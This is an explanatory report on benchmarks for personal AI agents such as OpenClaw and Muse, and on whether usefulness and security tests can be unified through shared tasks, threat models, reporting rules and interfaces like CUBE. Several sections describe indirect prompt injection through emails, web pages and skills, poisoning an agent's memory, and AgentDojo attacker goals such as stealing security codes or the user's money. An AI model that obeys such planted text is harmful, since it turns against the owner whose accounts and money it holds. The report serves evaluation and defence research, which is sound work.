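# Can security and capability benchmarks for personal AI agents be unified?

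## What is a personal agent, and how is one tested?

A personal agent is an AI system that has lasting access to one person's accounts, files and tools and acts on that person's behalf. The owner asks for something in ordinary words, such as a reply to an email or a table for six on Friday, and the agent looks up what it needs and carries out the steps. It sends the email itself, whereas a chatbot would only draft it. Because the agent has this access, anyone who manages to steer it can send mail from the owner's address and spend the owner's money. Researchers therefore test both how well an agent does the work and how easily someone can turn it against its owner. They use benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with rules for scoring the results, but they have mostly built separate benchmarks for usefulness and for security.

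Personal agents went from one programmer's open-source project to a mass-market product in under a year. The programmer, Peter Steinberger, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. OpenClaw is free, runs on the owner's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as Telegram. By mid-February 2026 it had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on GitHub, a code-hosting site where users star projects they like (Willison, 2026). *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most widely deployed personal agent of early 2026, with over 220,000 deployed copies. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) gives examples of everyday uses. An agent watches an inbox for messages from the children's school and passes on the ones about homework, or it finds a receipt and tells the owner's brother which iPad the owner bought for their father.

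Meta's Muse reached far more people, and faster. Meta released it in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026, and by 21 October more than 10 million people there had set it up, Mark Zuckerberg told analysts (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A quarter of them use it daily. Shopping is the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Muse also browses the web, sends email and books travel, and it runs in a separate virtual machine, or simulated computer, for each user (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*). Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes the product as secure and private, but in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz declines to give Muse or OpenAI's rival product, Dots, access to his email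 and bank details.

### From request to action

Suppose the owner of an OpenClaw agent sends it a message: reply to the landlord and file the lease.

The message goes first to the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and carries out its actions. OpenClaw is a harness, and the model inside it can come from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The model can only read and write text, so to use the inbox it writes a request for a tool, such as a search of the mail for the landlord's name, in a format the harness recognises. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the model's text input. The model reads the landlord's email and writes its next request, and the loop continues until the reply has been sent and the lease is saved in a folder.

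During that loop, the agent may need to know how its owner files documents. It could learn this from a skill, which is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, for using a service or doing a kind of task. In OpenClaw, a skill is a folder with a text file of documentation and, often, some scripts. Wang and colleagues point out that these scripts run directly on the owner's computer, even if the model hasn't inspected them.

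The agent also has persistent state, which it keeps between sessions in memory files, configuration files, installed skills and the like. Wang and colleagues sort OpenClaw's into what the agent can do (its skills), who it is (files with its persona, its operating rules and a profile of the owner) and what it knows (a memory file of learned facts and preferences). The harness loads these files into the model's context at the start of every session. The context may therefore already include the landlord's name, Mrs Okafor, and the owner's preference for short replies, and after the job the agent may add the date the lease runs out to its files. The owner can edit the files too, but the agent doesn't need approval for each change it makes. These changes help the agent serve its owner better over time, but a single bad entry can influence everything it does afterwards.

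### The parts of a benchmark

To test an agent on errands like this one, a researcher needs a task, a starting environment, an agent, a grader and a way to turn the grader's decisions into a score. In *ShellBench*, for example, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) built 100 everyday tasks from patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants, including choosing a restaurant for a group dinner.

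The task is the request itself: recommend a place that everyone can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that support the choice. The environment consists of the files, applications and services, real or simulated, in which the test takes place. Here it contains traps of an ordinary kind. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, while an email confirms that someone has hired the whole place that evening. A second restaurant has a free table, but at a more distant branch. (Other researchers use real services. Wang and colleagues connected their OpenClaw to working Gmail and Stripe accounts.)

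Every agent under test is a model running in a harness, and the same model can run in several harnesses. Koc and colleagues tried theirs in five, including OpenClaw and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. A score therefore measures the model and harness together, even when it is reported for the model alone.

The grader is the program, AI judge or person that decides whether a run succeeded or broke a rule. For the dinner task, it is another AI model that checks nine true-or-false criteria, and a run passes only if all nine hold. The score is the share of runs that pass. Of 846 runs, 828 (98%) chose the right restaurant and 220 (26%) passed. Of the runs that failed, 518 did so only because the recommendation did not name all the files it should have. The 26% score is correct by the benchmark's rules, and the owner did ask for the sources, but the score alone doesn't show how often the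 runs chose the right restaurant.

A capability benchmark needs only these parts. It measures whether the agent did the job, and its usual result is a task success rate, the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Some papers call this utility. A security benchmark measures whether an attacker succeeded, so it also needs hostile material in the environment, an attacker's goal that the material serves, and a check on whether the agent fulfilled that goal. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, as the benchmark defines it.

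### Attacks, misuse and mistakes

Personal agents can cause harm even without an attacker. Kovetz told CBS News that he worries about other people exploiting these agents and about agents going beyond what their owners told them to do. The owner may also have bad intentions. With the lease, an outsider might send an email that gets the agent to forward the document to a stranger. The owner might ask the agent to forge the landlord's signature. Or the agent might overwrite the only signed copy, even though everyone meant well.

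These cases call for different behaviour. A good agent refuses when its owner asks for a forgery. When an outsider interferes with a legitimate request, the agent should ignore the outsider and finish the task rather than refuse it. When an agent overwrites a lease by mistake, there is no attacker, so an attack success rate can't measure the failure. For mistakes, researchers can report an unsafe action rate, which is the share of safety-test runs in which the agent takes a harmful action, with or without an attacker. Some benchmarks mix these cases. Koc and colleagues list OS-Harm, whose 150 desktop tasks cover misuse, injected instructions and harmful mistakes, and OpenAgentSafety, whose 356 workplace tasks include both benign and malicious users. A single safety score from such a mixture could change for unrelated reasons.

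A benchmark that includes an attacker needs a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they control and what they want. In *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is an outsider who cannot message the agent directly and controls only content that the agent may come across, such as emails, web pages, files and skills. In half of the design, the attacker wants the agent to write malicious instructions into its persistent state. In the other half, the instructions are already there, and the attacker wants them to cause a harmful action during a later task. Wang and colleagues, testing the same kind of agent, assumed an attacker who can send it messages through the owner's channel. Li and colleagues object that this makes the attack too easy, because an agent has little reason to refuse when its apparent owner asks it to edit a configuration file. That seems right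 to me for most outsiders, who cannot use the owner's channel, though someone who has taken over the owner's messaging account could.

In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider attacks the agent only by placing instructions in content it reads, such as an email or web page. (In a direct prompt injection, the user writes the hostile text to try to override the developer's instructions to the model.) Indirect injection works because a language model receives the owner's request and an email from the landlord in the same stream of text, and it has no formal way to tell an instruction it should follow from a sentence it should only read.

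### AgentDojo, a worked example

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of attack into a benchmark, and many later researchers have built on its design. The team, from ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs, wrote four simulated environments: an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud storage; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Each holds made-up but plausible data, which the agent reads and changes through tools.

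A user task in AgentDojo consists of a written request, such as to count and summarise the appointments on a given day, and a short program that checks the result. The program inspects the agent's answer and the environment before and after the run, then returns pass or fail. An injection task has the same form, but it describes the attacker's goal, and its program checks whether the attacker achieved it. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment.

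| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs | Example of an attacker goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | Obtain a security code from the user's mail |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | Get a phishing link to another person |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Have the agent book the most expensive hotel |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Receive as much of the user's money as possible |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | |

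An attack can only test an agent that reads it. For each user task, the designers therefore recorded a sequence of tool calls that solves it and used the sequence to identify what the agent would have to read. They put the attacker's text there, in places that a third party could realistically control. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adds that the text sits within realistic content, such as the body of an email, whereas a cruder test would append it to a tool's output.

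The graders are deliberately ordinary programs. An AI judge would be quicker to set up, but the attacks are designed to plant instructions in any model that reads them, and a very good attack might hijack the judge too. In benchmarks where a language model simulates the applications, that model could be hijacked in the same way. Ordinary programs take more work, though, because someone has to write a check for every task and every attacker goal.

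Debenedetti and colleagues report three measures:

- Task success without attack, which they call benign utility, is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent solves when nobody interferes.
- Task success under attack is the share of the 629 pairs in which the agent solves the user's task correctly and without side effects from the attack.
- Attack success is the share of the 629 pairs in which the agent fulfils the attacker's goal.

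In the lease example, a planted email might be designed to get a copy sent to a stranger. If the agent ignores the email and finishes the job, the run counts towards task success under attack. If it answers the landlord and files the lease but also sends the stranger a copy, the run counts as an attack success and earns no credit for the task, even though the owner got everything they asked for. If the hostile text makes the agent stop halfway, both the attack and the task fail. Attack success rate is therefore a poor guide by itself, since an agent that never does anything has a rate of zero.

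Competence also affects the attack success rate in another way. Among the models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested in 2024, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack. The weaker models often fell for the injection but lacked the skill to complete the attacker's task. A low attack success rate can therefore come from resistance or from incompetence, and task success is needed to tell which. Comparing task success with and without an attack takes some care, because the two measures weight the environments differently. Banking supplies about 16% of the user tasks but 23% of the pairs of user tasks and attacks, so part of any gap may come from the different mix.

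AgentDojo is designed to be extended beyond its 629 pairs. It argues that building a defence against any particular known attack is easy, so a fair test needs an adaptive attack, one that the attacker revises in response to the system or defence it targets. Other researchers can therefore add their own attacks, defences and tasks. AgentDojo can also score a collection of attacks together, counting the attacker as successful on a pair if any attack in the collection works. This approximates an attacker who picks the best method for each occasion.

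Other researchers have built on AgentDojo, which has grown to more than 900 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. Researchers can also give an agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to test whether it is capable of carrying it out. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses AgentDojo as its main environment for comparing 13 models from six providers.

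AgentDojo lacks most of what makes an agent personal. Its agents get a purpose-built function for each thing they might do in an application, whereas Li and colleagues observe that agents like OpenClaw more often work through a command line, a web browser and their skills. AgentDojo also has no equivalent of the memory file or the installed skill, so an attack has to succeed during the current task. Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 330 cases around these missing features, and its attacks succeed substantially more often than AgentDojo's. In the lease example, AgentDojo could detect an agent that sends the document to a stranger today, but not one that files the lease correctly, saves a line from the planted email to its memory, and sends the stranger next year's lease.

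## How divided are the tests, and what would it mean to unify them?

Tests of usefulness and tests of security are only partly separate. Many benchmarks of everyday work now check for some kind of unsafe behaviour, and some security benchmarks, including AgentDojo, also check whether the agent completed its task. Four papers from 2025 and 2026 count what existing benchmarks cover and find large gaps, though each paper covers a mostly different set of benchmarks.

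### What the counts show

Koc and colleagues listed the features of ShellBench and 26 other agent benchmarks. Fifteen of the 27 have safety criteria, meaning a policy or safety constraint can affect the grade on an ordinary task. Nine of those 15 include personal errands, and seven of the nine also compare more than one harness. Someone choosing a personal agent would want all three features.

The seven benchmarks that test safety don't all test the same kind. AppWorld, where agents write code to operate nine simulated everyday apps, fails a run that makes changes nobody requested. τ-bench has the agent serve customers under a written policy. Neither check needs an attacker. AgentDojo, *ClawsBench* (2026) and WildClawBench do plant hostile material, though only 24 of the 44 tasks in ClawsBench and 10 of the 60 in WildClawBench test safety. In ShellBench, a safety criterion may be whether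 the agent kept private information out of an email, or whether its plan for the day left someone free to collect a child from school. All of this is worth checking, but an owner can't tell from a tick in the safety column whether anyone tried to attack the agent.

The comparison is also slanted toward Koc and colleagues' own benchmark, because they picked features that set it apart. Their paper doesn't include the sheet they used to code the other benchmarks, and their list omits well-known security benchmarks such as InjecAgent and AgentHarm.

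*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 274 papers, including some from 2026 added in a later revision. Of these, 86 deal with threats to agents, and 25 of the 86 measure agents' weaknesses rather than introduce a new attack. Fourteen of those 25 test attacks that arrive through tool responses, such as the text of an email the agent has fetched, and nine test attacks in the user's own messages. Only one tests attacks on the agent's memory, and none tests attacks through messages between agents. The shortage of memory tests matters most for personal agents, and a benchmark that resets the agent between tasks can't detect a poisoned memory.

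Researchers rarely reuse each other's tests. Shahriar and colleagues found 124 different benchmarks and datasets in the threat papers, 93 of which appear in only one paper. Only four of the other 31 were made specifically for agent security: AgentDojo, InjecAgent, AgentHarm and BrowserART. Anyone who wants to rank two defences will therefore usually have to run both again.

The survey also has the most direct count of the split between security and usefulness. Of its 86 papers, 66 report an attack success rate or an equivalent as their headline result, but only 19 of those 66 also report how well the agent did its legitimate work under the same attack. Readers need that second figure to interpret a low attack success rate, and the other 47 papers omit it.

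### What the benchmarks leave out

A personal agent's security also depends on the platform around the model: what permissions it grants, what it logs, and how the owner can undo damage. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, looked for these things in ten security benchmarks. They sorted research by the stage of a system's life it addresses, from specification and design to deployment and daily operation, and placed all ten benchmarks in the testing stage, which is almost true by definition because a benchmark is a test. More informatively, they also proposed eight measures of a well-run platform and checked which benchmarks covered each one.

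| Proposed measure | What it would tell the owner | Benchmarks covering it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability overreach rate | How often the agent uses a tool beyond its declared permissions | 0 of 10 |
| Mean time to recovery | How long the system takes to recover from a successful attack | 0 of 10 |
| Provenance completeness | Whether actions and memory entries carry a verifiable source | 0 of 10 |
| Plan mutation coverage | Whether the agent needs fresh approval when its plan changes | 0 of 10 |
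| Memory cross-session persistence | Whether corrupted memory carries over into later sessions | 1 of 10, in part |
| Operational audit breadth | Whether the logs record enough to investigate an incident | 0 of 10 |
| Revocation time to containment | How soon withdrawing a permission contains the damage | 0 of 10 |
| Agent efficiency under safeguards | How well the agent still works with its defences switched on | 3 of 10, in part |

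Six of the eight measures have no coverage. Suppose a planted email gets a line into the memory of the agent that files the lease. The owner would want to know where the line came from, what the agent has done because of it, and how to remove it. None of the ten benchmarks tests whether the system could help with that.

The zeros need careful interpretation, though, because Chen and colleagues devised the measures themselves after the benchmarks existed, and a single analyst did the coding. Benchmark designers also can't fill some of the gaps alone. Nobody can measure how often an agent exceeds its permissions until agents come with a standard, machine-readable list of them. Similarly, testing how well a skill registry screens for malicious skills requires an agreed account of how registries should work.

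*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, September 2026) reviews 11 security benchmarks, ten of which test only single agents. The exception, TAMAS, has 300 adversarial tasks for groups of agents, which partly fills a category that was empty in the Shahriar survey. This selection also covers memory better, since AgentPoison, Agent Security Bench and AgentLAB all include attacks on it. The difference comes partly from how the reviewers classify papers (Shahriar and colleagues discuss AgentPoison as an attack) and partly from newer work, such as AgentLAB and the benchmark from Li and colleagues. Baek and colleagues note that their counts describe only the studies they selected.

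Even the 11 benchmarks on one short list are hard to compare. Their sizes are given in different units. AgentDojo has 97 tasks and 629 security cases, MCP Security Bench has 2,000 attack instances, and a large public red-teaming exercise has 1.8 million attacks. Most of the 11 report an attack success rate, but "success" may mean that the agent produced a forbidden sentence, chose a bad tool, leaked a document or changed a file.

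The division also shows in how little the lists of benchmarks overlap. Koc and colleagues' ShellBench table has 27 benchmarks, Chen and colleagues' security review has ten and Baek and colleagues' security review has 11. Together they include 44 different benchmarks, and only AgentDojo is on all three lists. It is also the only benchmark that the ShellBench table, which leans towards everyday usefulness, shares with either security review.

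### Similar names, different tests

The names add to the confusion, because two different projects from 2026 share the name SafeClawBench. For the *SafeClawBench* presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, the designers ran 436 adversarial tasks on three agent platforms with five models. They put marked credentials in the environment and tracked whether these leaked through any of nine output channels. The other *SafeClawBench* (2026), from June, scores several stages of failure separately, beginning with whether the model accepts the attacker's goal in its written reply. A "SafeClawBench failure" could therefore mean that a secret leaked, or only that a model agreed in writing to something it should have refused. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) introduced the similarly named SafeClawArena, also in June.

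The names ClawsBench and *ClawBench* (2026) differ by one letter. ClawsBench uses simulated workspaces and grades safety in more than half of its tasks. ClawBench sets 153 everyday tasks on live websites, and Koc and colleagues coded it as having no safety criteria. An owner who confused the two might take a good ClawBench result on booking and shopping as evidence that an agent is safe.

### Why the tests grew apart

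The division probably arose in part because researchers were asking different questions. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) note in *Agentic AI Security* that earlier surveys of autonomous agents mostly described what agents can do and how to benchmark it, while others discussed trust and risk without concentrating on security. But the research communities were always in some contact. AgentDojo and OSWorld, a capability benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, appeared in the same track of the same conference in 2024, and the OS-Harm team then built their safety tests on top of OSWorld. Different funders or publication incentives may also have contributed, but that is conjecture.

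The practical reasons have better support. A test of usefulness benefits from being realistic, while a test of security needs a setting where failures don't hurt anyone. These needs conflict in ClawBench, where agents work on real websites and finishing a task would place a real order or send a real application. To prevent this, a person first does each task and identifies the one web request that would complete it, and the test software blocks that request when the agent makes it. The method works because the designers know in advance which action to stop. A successful attacker could send the agent elsewhere, where the block wouldn't apply. Adding attacks to ClawBench would therefore require a different safety design as well as hostile web pages.

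Security researchers have also taken shortcuts. According to *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, they usually start from already documented attacks and run a real model inside a simple harness they wrote themselves. This is easier than testing a complete product, but it leaves out much of what the product's developers built. Shahriar and colleagues also attribute the large number of attacks through the chat window partly to convenience, because these attacks don't need tools, memory or other agents.

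### Five meanings of "unify"

Unifying the benchmarks could mean any of five things, and each would help the owner with the lease in a different way if they were choosing between two agents.

| Sense of "unify" | What the benchmarks would share | What the owner could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Common interface | A standard way to connect any agent to any benchmark | How the two agents on offer do across many tests |
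| Common tasks | The same errands and environment for usefulness and security | Whether the agent that resists attacks also gets the lease filed |
| Common threat model | The same attacker, with the same access and aims | Which agent better resists an attacker the owner might face |
| Common reporting rules | The same facts published alongside every score | Whether two published scores are comparable |
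| Single score | One number that combines usefulness and security | Which agent ranks higher overall |

**A common interface** would mainly help with coverage. The proposal for CUBE, one such interface, counts over 300 agent benchmarks, and connecting each agent to each benchmark by hand is a lot of work. A common interface would also let testers use the agent people install instead of a researcher's simplified version. Koc and colleagues packaged their tasks in an existing format called Harbor and ran them in five harnesses. They tested two of Meta's models this way but not Meta's Muse harness, so someone considering Muse can learn about its models from the results, but not about the product. A common interface would fix this only if Meta let testers connect Muse to it.

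Even if Wang et al. and Li et al. ran their attacks through the same connector, they would still disagree about whether the attacker can use the owner's channel, because an interface doesn't determine what happens in the test.

Testing usefulness and security on the same tasks would show whether an agent is both useful and secure. When the two scores come from different tasks, an agent may look secure only because its security test was easy. Shared tasks can also reveal failures that a capability test alone would count as successes. In ShellBench, 11% of the attempts that met every correctness criterion failed a safety criterion.

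AgentDojo has had common tasks since 2024, but not a common interface or a single score. Benchmarks that share tasks can also still assume different attackers. For example, two teams could both start from the lease errand, and one could add a hostile email while the other added a malicious skill.

**A common threat model** would let the owner match the test to their circumstances. Almost anyone can send the owner an email, far fewer people can get a skill installed, and fewer still can take over the owner's messaging account. An agent might resist an attack by email but fail against one through a skill, and a combined attack success rate would hide the difference. Baek and colleagues want every benchmark to state what the attacker knows, what they can do, what privileges they have and how long the attack lasts.

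Benchmarks could agree on all of that and share nothing else. AgentDojo and the benchmark from Li and colleagues already assume a similar outsider, but they give the agent very different tools and memory. If an agent did worse on Li and colleagues' benchmark than on AgentDojo, its owner wouldn't know whether the attacks were better or the agent had more ways to go wrong.

**Common reporting rules** would leave every test as it is and change what researchers publish about it. This would clear up a good deal of confusion. Shahriar and colleagues point to two 2025 studies that both give an average attack success rate of 84.30%, one across 13 models and the other across three kinds of application. The studies counted different events, so the match means nothing. In WASP, a benchmark of web agents, simple injections got models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet to start following the attacker's instructions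 in up to 86% of cases, but the models completed the attacker's goal in only 17%. Either figure could be reported as the attack success rate.

Several groups have proposed rules that would help:

- Shahriar and colleagues want every rate to come with its denominator and its definition of success. They also want papers to report task success under the same attack, and the cost in computing and time.
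- Baek and colleagues would separate three levels of attack success: the model's reply changes, the agent's goal or chosen action changes, or something outside the agent verifiably changes.
- *ClawProBench* (2026) recommends labels that show whether an entry was tuned for the benchmark or had already been exposed to it, and warns that hidden reruns and settings can make a leaderboard misleading.
- Chen and colleagues would have benchmarks also report which stages of a system's life they cover, how realistic the deployment is, and whether attacks persist between sessions.

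SafeClawBench, from June, shows why the level of success matters. It moved matched tasks from a text-only test into a sandbox with working tools, and many cases that had passed the text test ended in harm. It advises users to decide which outcome they care about before comparing models. An owner could follow that advice today if each score were clearly labeled with the outcome it measures, even if the benchmarks shared no tasks.

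**A single score** is the easiest result to use, because it would let the owner sort a list and take the top agent. ShellBench's all-or-nothing grading already combines correctness and safety this way for each run. But very different failures then count the same. An answer fails whether it omits the name of a source file or passes a bank access token to the wrong colleague. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that their safety results don't measure how severe a failure would be.

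A score that adds or subtracts rates has a similar problem. If one agent completes 90% of its tasks and falls for 30% of attacks, while another completes 70% and falls for 10%, subtracting attack success from task success gives both a score of 60, which doesn't help the owner choose between them. The first agent is probably the better choice if the owner only wants restaurant bookings, and the second if the agent can also pay bills from the owner's bank account.

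A single score can also be computed without any of the other four kinds of unification. Anyone can average a task success rate from one benchmark with an attack success rate from another, even if the two benchmarks use different harnesses and attackers. The resulting scores will rank every agent, but the owner can't tell whether the top agent is better or was just given easier tests.

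## Can any agent be run on any benchmark through a common interface?

Any agent can mostly be run on any test of usefulness through a common interface. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Harbor, whose task format ShellBench uses, supported 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks by May 2026. Several other systems do something similar. Security tests can use the same interfaces, but these have no standard place for some things the tests need, such as a memory file that carries over from one task to the next.

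### The arithmetic of connectors

Benchmarks differ in how they set out tasks, start environments and return scores, and harnesses differ in how they take requests and call tools. Running a harness on a benchmark therefore requires a connector, which is code that translates between the two. Ten harnesses and 30 benchmarks need 300 connectors if each pair gets its own, but only 40 if each harness and each benchmark connects to one shared protocol. An eleventh harness then needs one more connector instead of 30.

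Connectors take a lot of work because benchmarks differ so much. *CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026) compares four popular ones. WebArena's tasks all share the same private copies of websites. OSWorld runs a full desktop operating system and needs over 20 GB of memory per agent. SWE-bench gives each programming task its own container, a lightweight isolated environment. GAIA sends the agent onto the live internet and supplies no tools, so researchers have to build their own.

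A shared protocol reduces the programming needed to connect agents to benchmarks more than it reduces the work of checking that each pair runs. A2E, an evaluation system from Shanghai AI Laboratory, offers 23 benchmarks and nine agent frameworks, which makes 207 possible pairs. In *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a pair's presence in the system doesn't mean it has passed an end-to-end test, so anyone who wants that assurance still has to check all 207.

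### How CUBE works

CUBE (Common Unified Benchmark Environments) is a standard that Lacoste and colleagues proposed in March 2026. Developers would wrap a benchmark once, and any platform that follows the standard could then use it to test or train agents. CUBE combines two existing conventions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for agents to discover and call tools. Gym is a reinforcement learning interface in which a program resets an environment, takes an action and gets back an observation and a reward.

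The standard has four layers, and the task layer covers a single errand. Suppose someone had wrapped the lease errand in CUBE. The test runner, which is the software that conducts the evaluation, would work with the agent like this:

1. The test runner starts the task with `cube/spawn` and receives a web address for a fresh copy of the inbox and folders.
2. The agent sends `tools/list` and gets back a description of each tool, such as one for searching the mail and one for saving a file.
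3. The agent sends `tools/call` with a tool's name and inputs, in this case a mail search for "Okafor". The result contains the landlord's email, or an error. The agent can do other things while it waits, which helps with slow tools such as web search.
4. When the agent has replied to Mrs Okafor and saved the lease, the test runner calls `cube/evaluate`. This returns a reward and shows whether the run has ended.
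5. The test runner calls `cube/reset` to put the inbox and folders back as they were. It can supply a seed number so that any random details come out the same way again. A final call, `cube/close`, cleans up.

The benchmark layer lists the available tasks, starts and stops them, and manages anything they share, such as WebArena's websites. The package layer covers installation. Benchmark developers specify what a benchmark needs, such as a virtual machine, and whoever runs the test decides whether to run that on a laptop or in the cloud. The registry is a public catalogue with each benchmark's licence, hardware needs and download link.

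Every CUBE package must also include a few debug tasks and a debug agent, a script containing their solutions. The script uses no language model, so it should get a reward of exactly 1.0 every time. If it files the lease correctly and scores zero, the fault is in the benchmark or its wrapper. The debug agent can't catch a grader that is too lenient, because the script would still score 1.0 if the grader also passed agents that never filed the lease.

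The stress tests run many tasks at once to check that repeated resets give the same result, that tasks don't interfere with each other, and that the benchmark stays within its declared computing resources.

### How the other systems differ

Harbor began as the software for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Every Harbor task consists of an instruction, an environment, tests and a solution. Harbor runs complete agents, such as Claude Code, in their own harnesses. CUBE instead gives the agent a set of tools to call. CUBE's own test runner, AI Alliance's *cube-harness*, also requires each agent to implement a particular protocol. This could make CUBE tests less realistic for an agent like OpenClaw, which mostly works through the command line, the browser and its skills.

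Harbor creates a container for each task but doesn't manage services that several tasks share. Lacoste and colleagues say this is why Harbor's catalogue lacked WebArena and OSWorld in March. Harbor also doesn't translate between model providers. *Polar* (2026) points out that testing a Qwen model in Claude Code requires a separate service that accepts requests in Anthropic's format.

In AgentBeats, an assessor agent runs the task, interprets the outcome and assigns the score. It exchanges messages with the agent under test through a protocol called A2A (agent-to-agent). *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes the main benefit as letting a developer add A2A support once and then enter the agent in many assessments. In security tests, an assessor that uses a language model to interpret replies could itself be hijacked, a risk AgentDojo avoids by grading with ordinary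 programs.

Exgentic leaves agents and benchmarks as they are and puts translators between them. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which is mainly for comparing results, runs combinations of models and harnesses on existing benchmarks and, as *Harness-Bench* (2026) notes, studies their accuracy, costs and logs. *AgentCompass* (2026) separates the benchmark, the harness and the environment so that testers can change one and keep the others. Its harnesses include OpenClaw. A2E converts benchmark items into a common task format and records each run in a common form. *UniACE* (2026) instead runs every benchmark through one fixed harness, which makes models easier to compare but can't show how an installed product behaves.

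| System | What it standardises | Reported size | Limits on what it can host |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | How a benchmark offers its tasks, tools and scores | 10 benchmarks (April 2026) | Meant for any type of benchmark, but each needs a wrapper |
| Harbor | The four parts of a task | 80+ benchmarks, 22 agents (May 2026) | No management of services shared between tasks |
| AgentBeats | Messages between an assessor and an agent | 250+ benchmarks (March 2026) | Each benchmark needs an assessor agent |
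| Exgentic | Translation between existing agents and benchmarks | Not given in the CUBE paper | Each benchmark needs an adaptor |
| HAL | Runs, costs and logs | Coding, web, science and customer service | No support for training agents |
| AgentCompass | Benchmark, harness and environment as separate parts | 20+ benchmarks (July 2026) | No security benchmark built in |
| A2E | Task format and record of each run | 23 benchmarks, 9 frameworks | Text, tool-use and sandbox tasks; no security benchmark built in |

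The descriptions of Exgentic and HAL, and the figure for AgentBeats, come from the CUBE paper by Lacoste and colleagues, who are promoting their own standard. However, four of Exgentic's developers co-wrote the paper.

Moving a benchmark to a new system can also change it. To check for this, Shi and colleagues run the same agent and model on the original benchmark and on the Harbor version and compare the scores. Some problems still got past this check. In all four GAIA2 tasks that reached their human reviewers, the Harbor version never triggered the simulated events that the grader was waiting for, so every run timed out whatever the agent did. AgentCompass scores also differ from official ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.7 points lower on DeepSearchQA, a research benchmark, and GLM-5.2 scored 15 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. Different harness versions may explain some of these gaps.

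### Is a new standard necessary?

Lacoste and colleagues discuss several alternatives to CUBE, including letting platforms compete until the best one wins. Against this option, they argue that platforms are already splitting by purpose, some for evaluation and others for training, so there may never be a single winner. They also argue that without a shared interface, platforms compete on how many benchmarks they have connected rather than on how well they work.

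Events since March partly support relying on the market. Harbor has grown from about 46 benchmark adapters to more than 80. NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's platform for training and testing agents, has grown from about 40 environments to more than 100, according to NVIDIA's *Browse Environments*, and it can use environments from Harbor. Platforms are therefore connecting to each other without CUBE, though each connection still takes work.

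Researchers could also write converters between the existing formats. Lacoste and colleagues object that this only moves the work, because someone still has to write a converter for each pair. That is true of converters written pair by pair, but Exgentic translates through one common protocol, so it needs 40 connectors rather than 300, the same as CUBE. CUBE's advantage would be that developers wrap their own new benchmarks, when they know them best, instead of leaving this to whoever maintains the converters.

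The remaining alternative is to agree on a few canonical benchmarks and ignore the rest. Lacoste and colleagues argue that developers would tailor their agents to those few, and that canonical benchmarks tend to become worse measures of real-world performance.

The Harbor results make this alternative look better than it did in March. Shi and colleagues scored 16 combinations of model and harness, including models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 54 benchmarks and found that a single general ability explained most of the variation. They selected 12 benchmarks, and the ranking on each of the others had a correlation of at least 0.7 with the ranking on at least one of the 12. A dozen benchmarks may therefore be enough to rank agents by general capability.

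A short list of benchmarks chosen for capability may not be enough for security, because it could miss differences in safety. StrongReject, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, was easy for these agents but was still one of the benchmarks that added independent information. This evidence is limited, since StrongReject is only one benchmark and tests misuse rather than attacks by outsiders.

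### How far has CUBE got?

Lacoste and colleagues aimed to reach critical mass by the end of 2026 but did not say how many benchmarks or platforms that would take. They knew that platform developers would hesitate to adopt a standard with few benchmarks, and benchmark authors would hesitate to support one with few platforms. They therefore planned to wrap some popular benchmarks themselves and build connectors for NeMo Gym and OpenEnv, a framework for training environments from Meta and Hugging Face.

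CUBE had nine benchmarks in March. The AI Alliance's *CUBE* announcement in April put the number at ten, out of 307 published agent benchmarks, and said connections to major platforms were still in development. It also forecast 500 to 700 published benchmarks by the end of the year, so CUBE has to grow quickly to keep its share of about 3%. PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists CUBE versions of at least nine benchmarks under two accounts. All nine test capability, in areas such as web browsing, desktop work and fixing bugs.

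The AI Alliance's *CUBE Registry* was also unfinished in mid-2026. Its entries for *OSWorld*, *Terminal-Bench 2*, *SWE-bench Verified* and *SWE-bench Live* all had the status "degraded". According to the registry's guide, a benchmark gets this status when it fails its stress test in the cloud. But the OSWorld and Terminal-Bench 2 entries also listed this test as not yet run, so the label may not mean anything is broken. OSWorld had no submitted results, and Terminal-Bench 2 had two.

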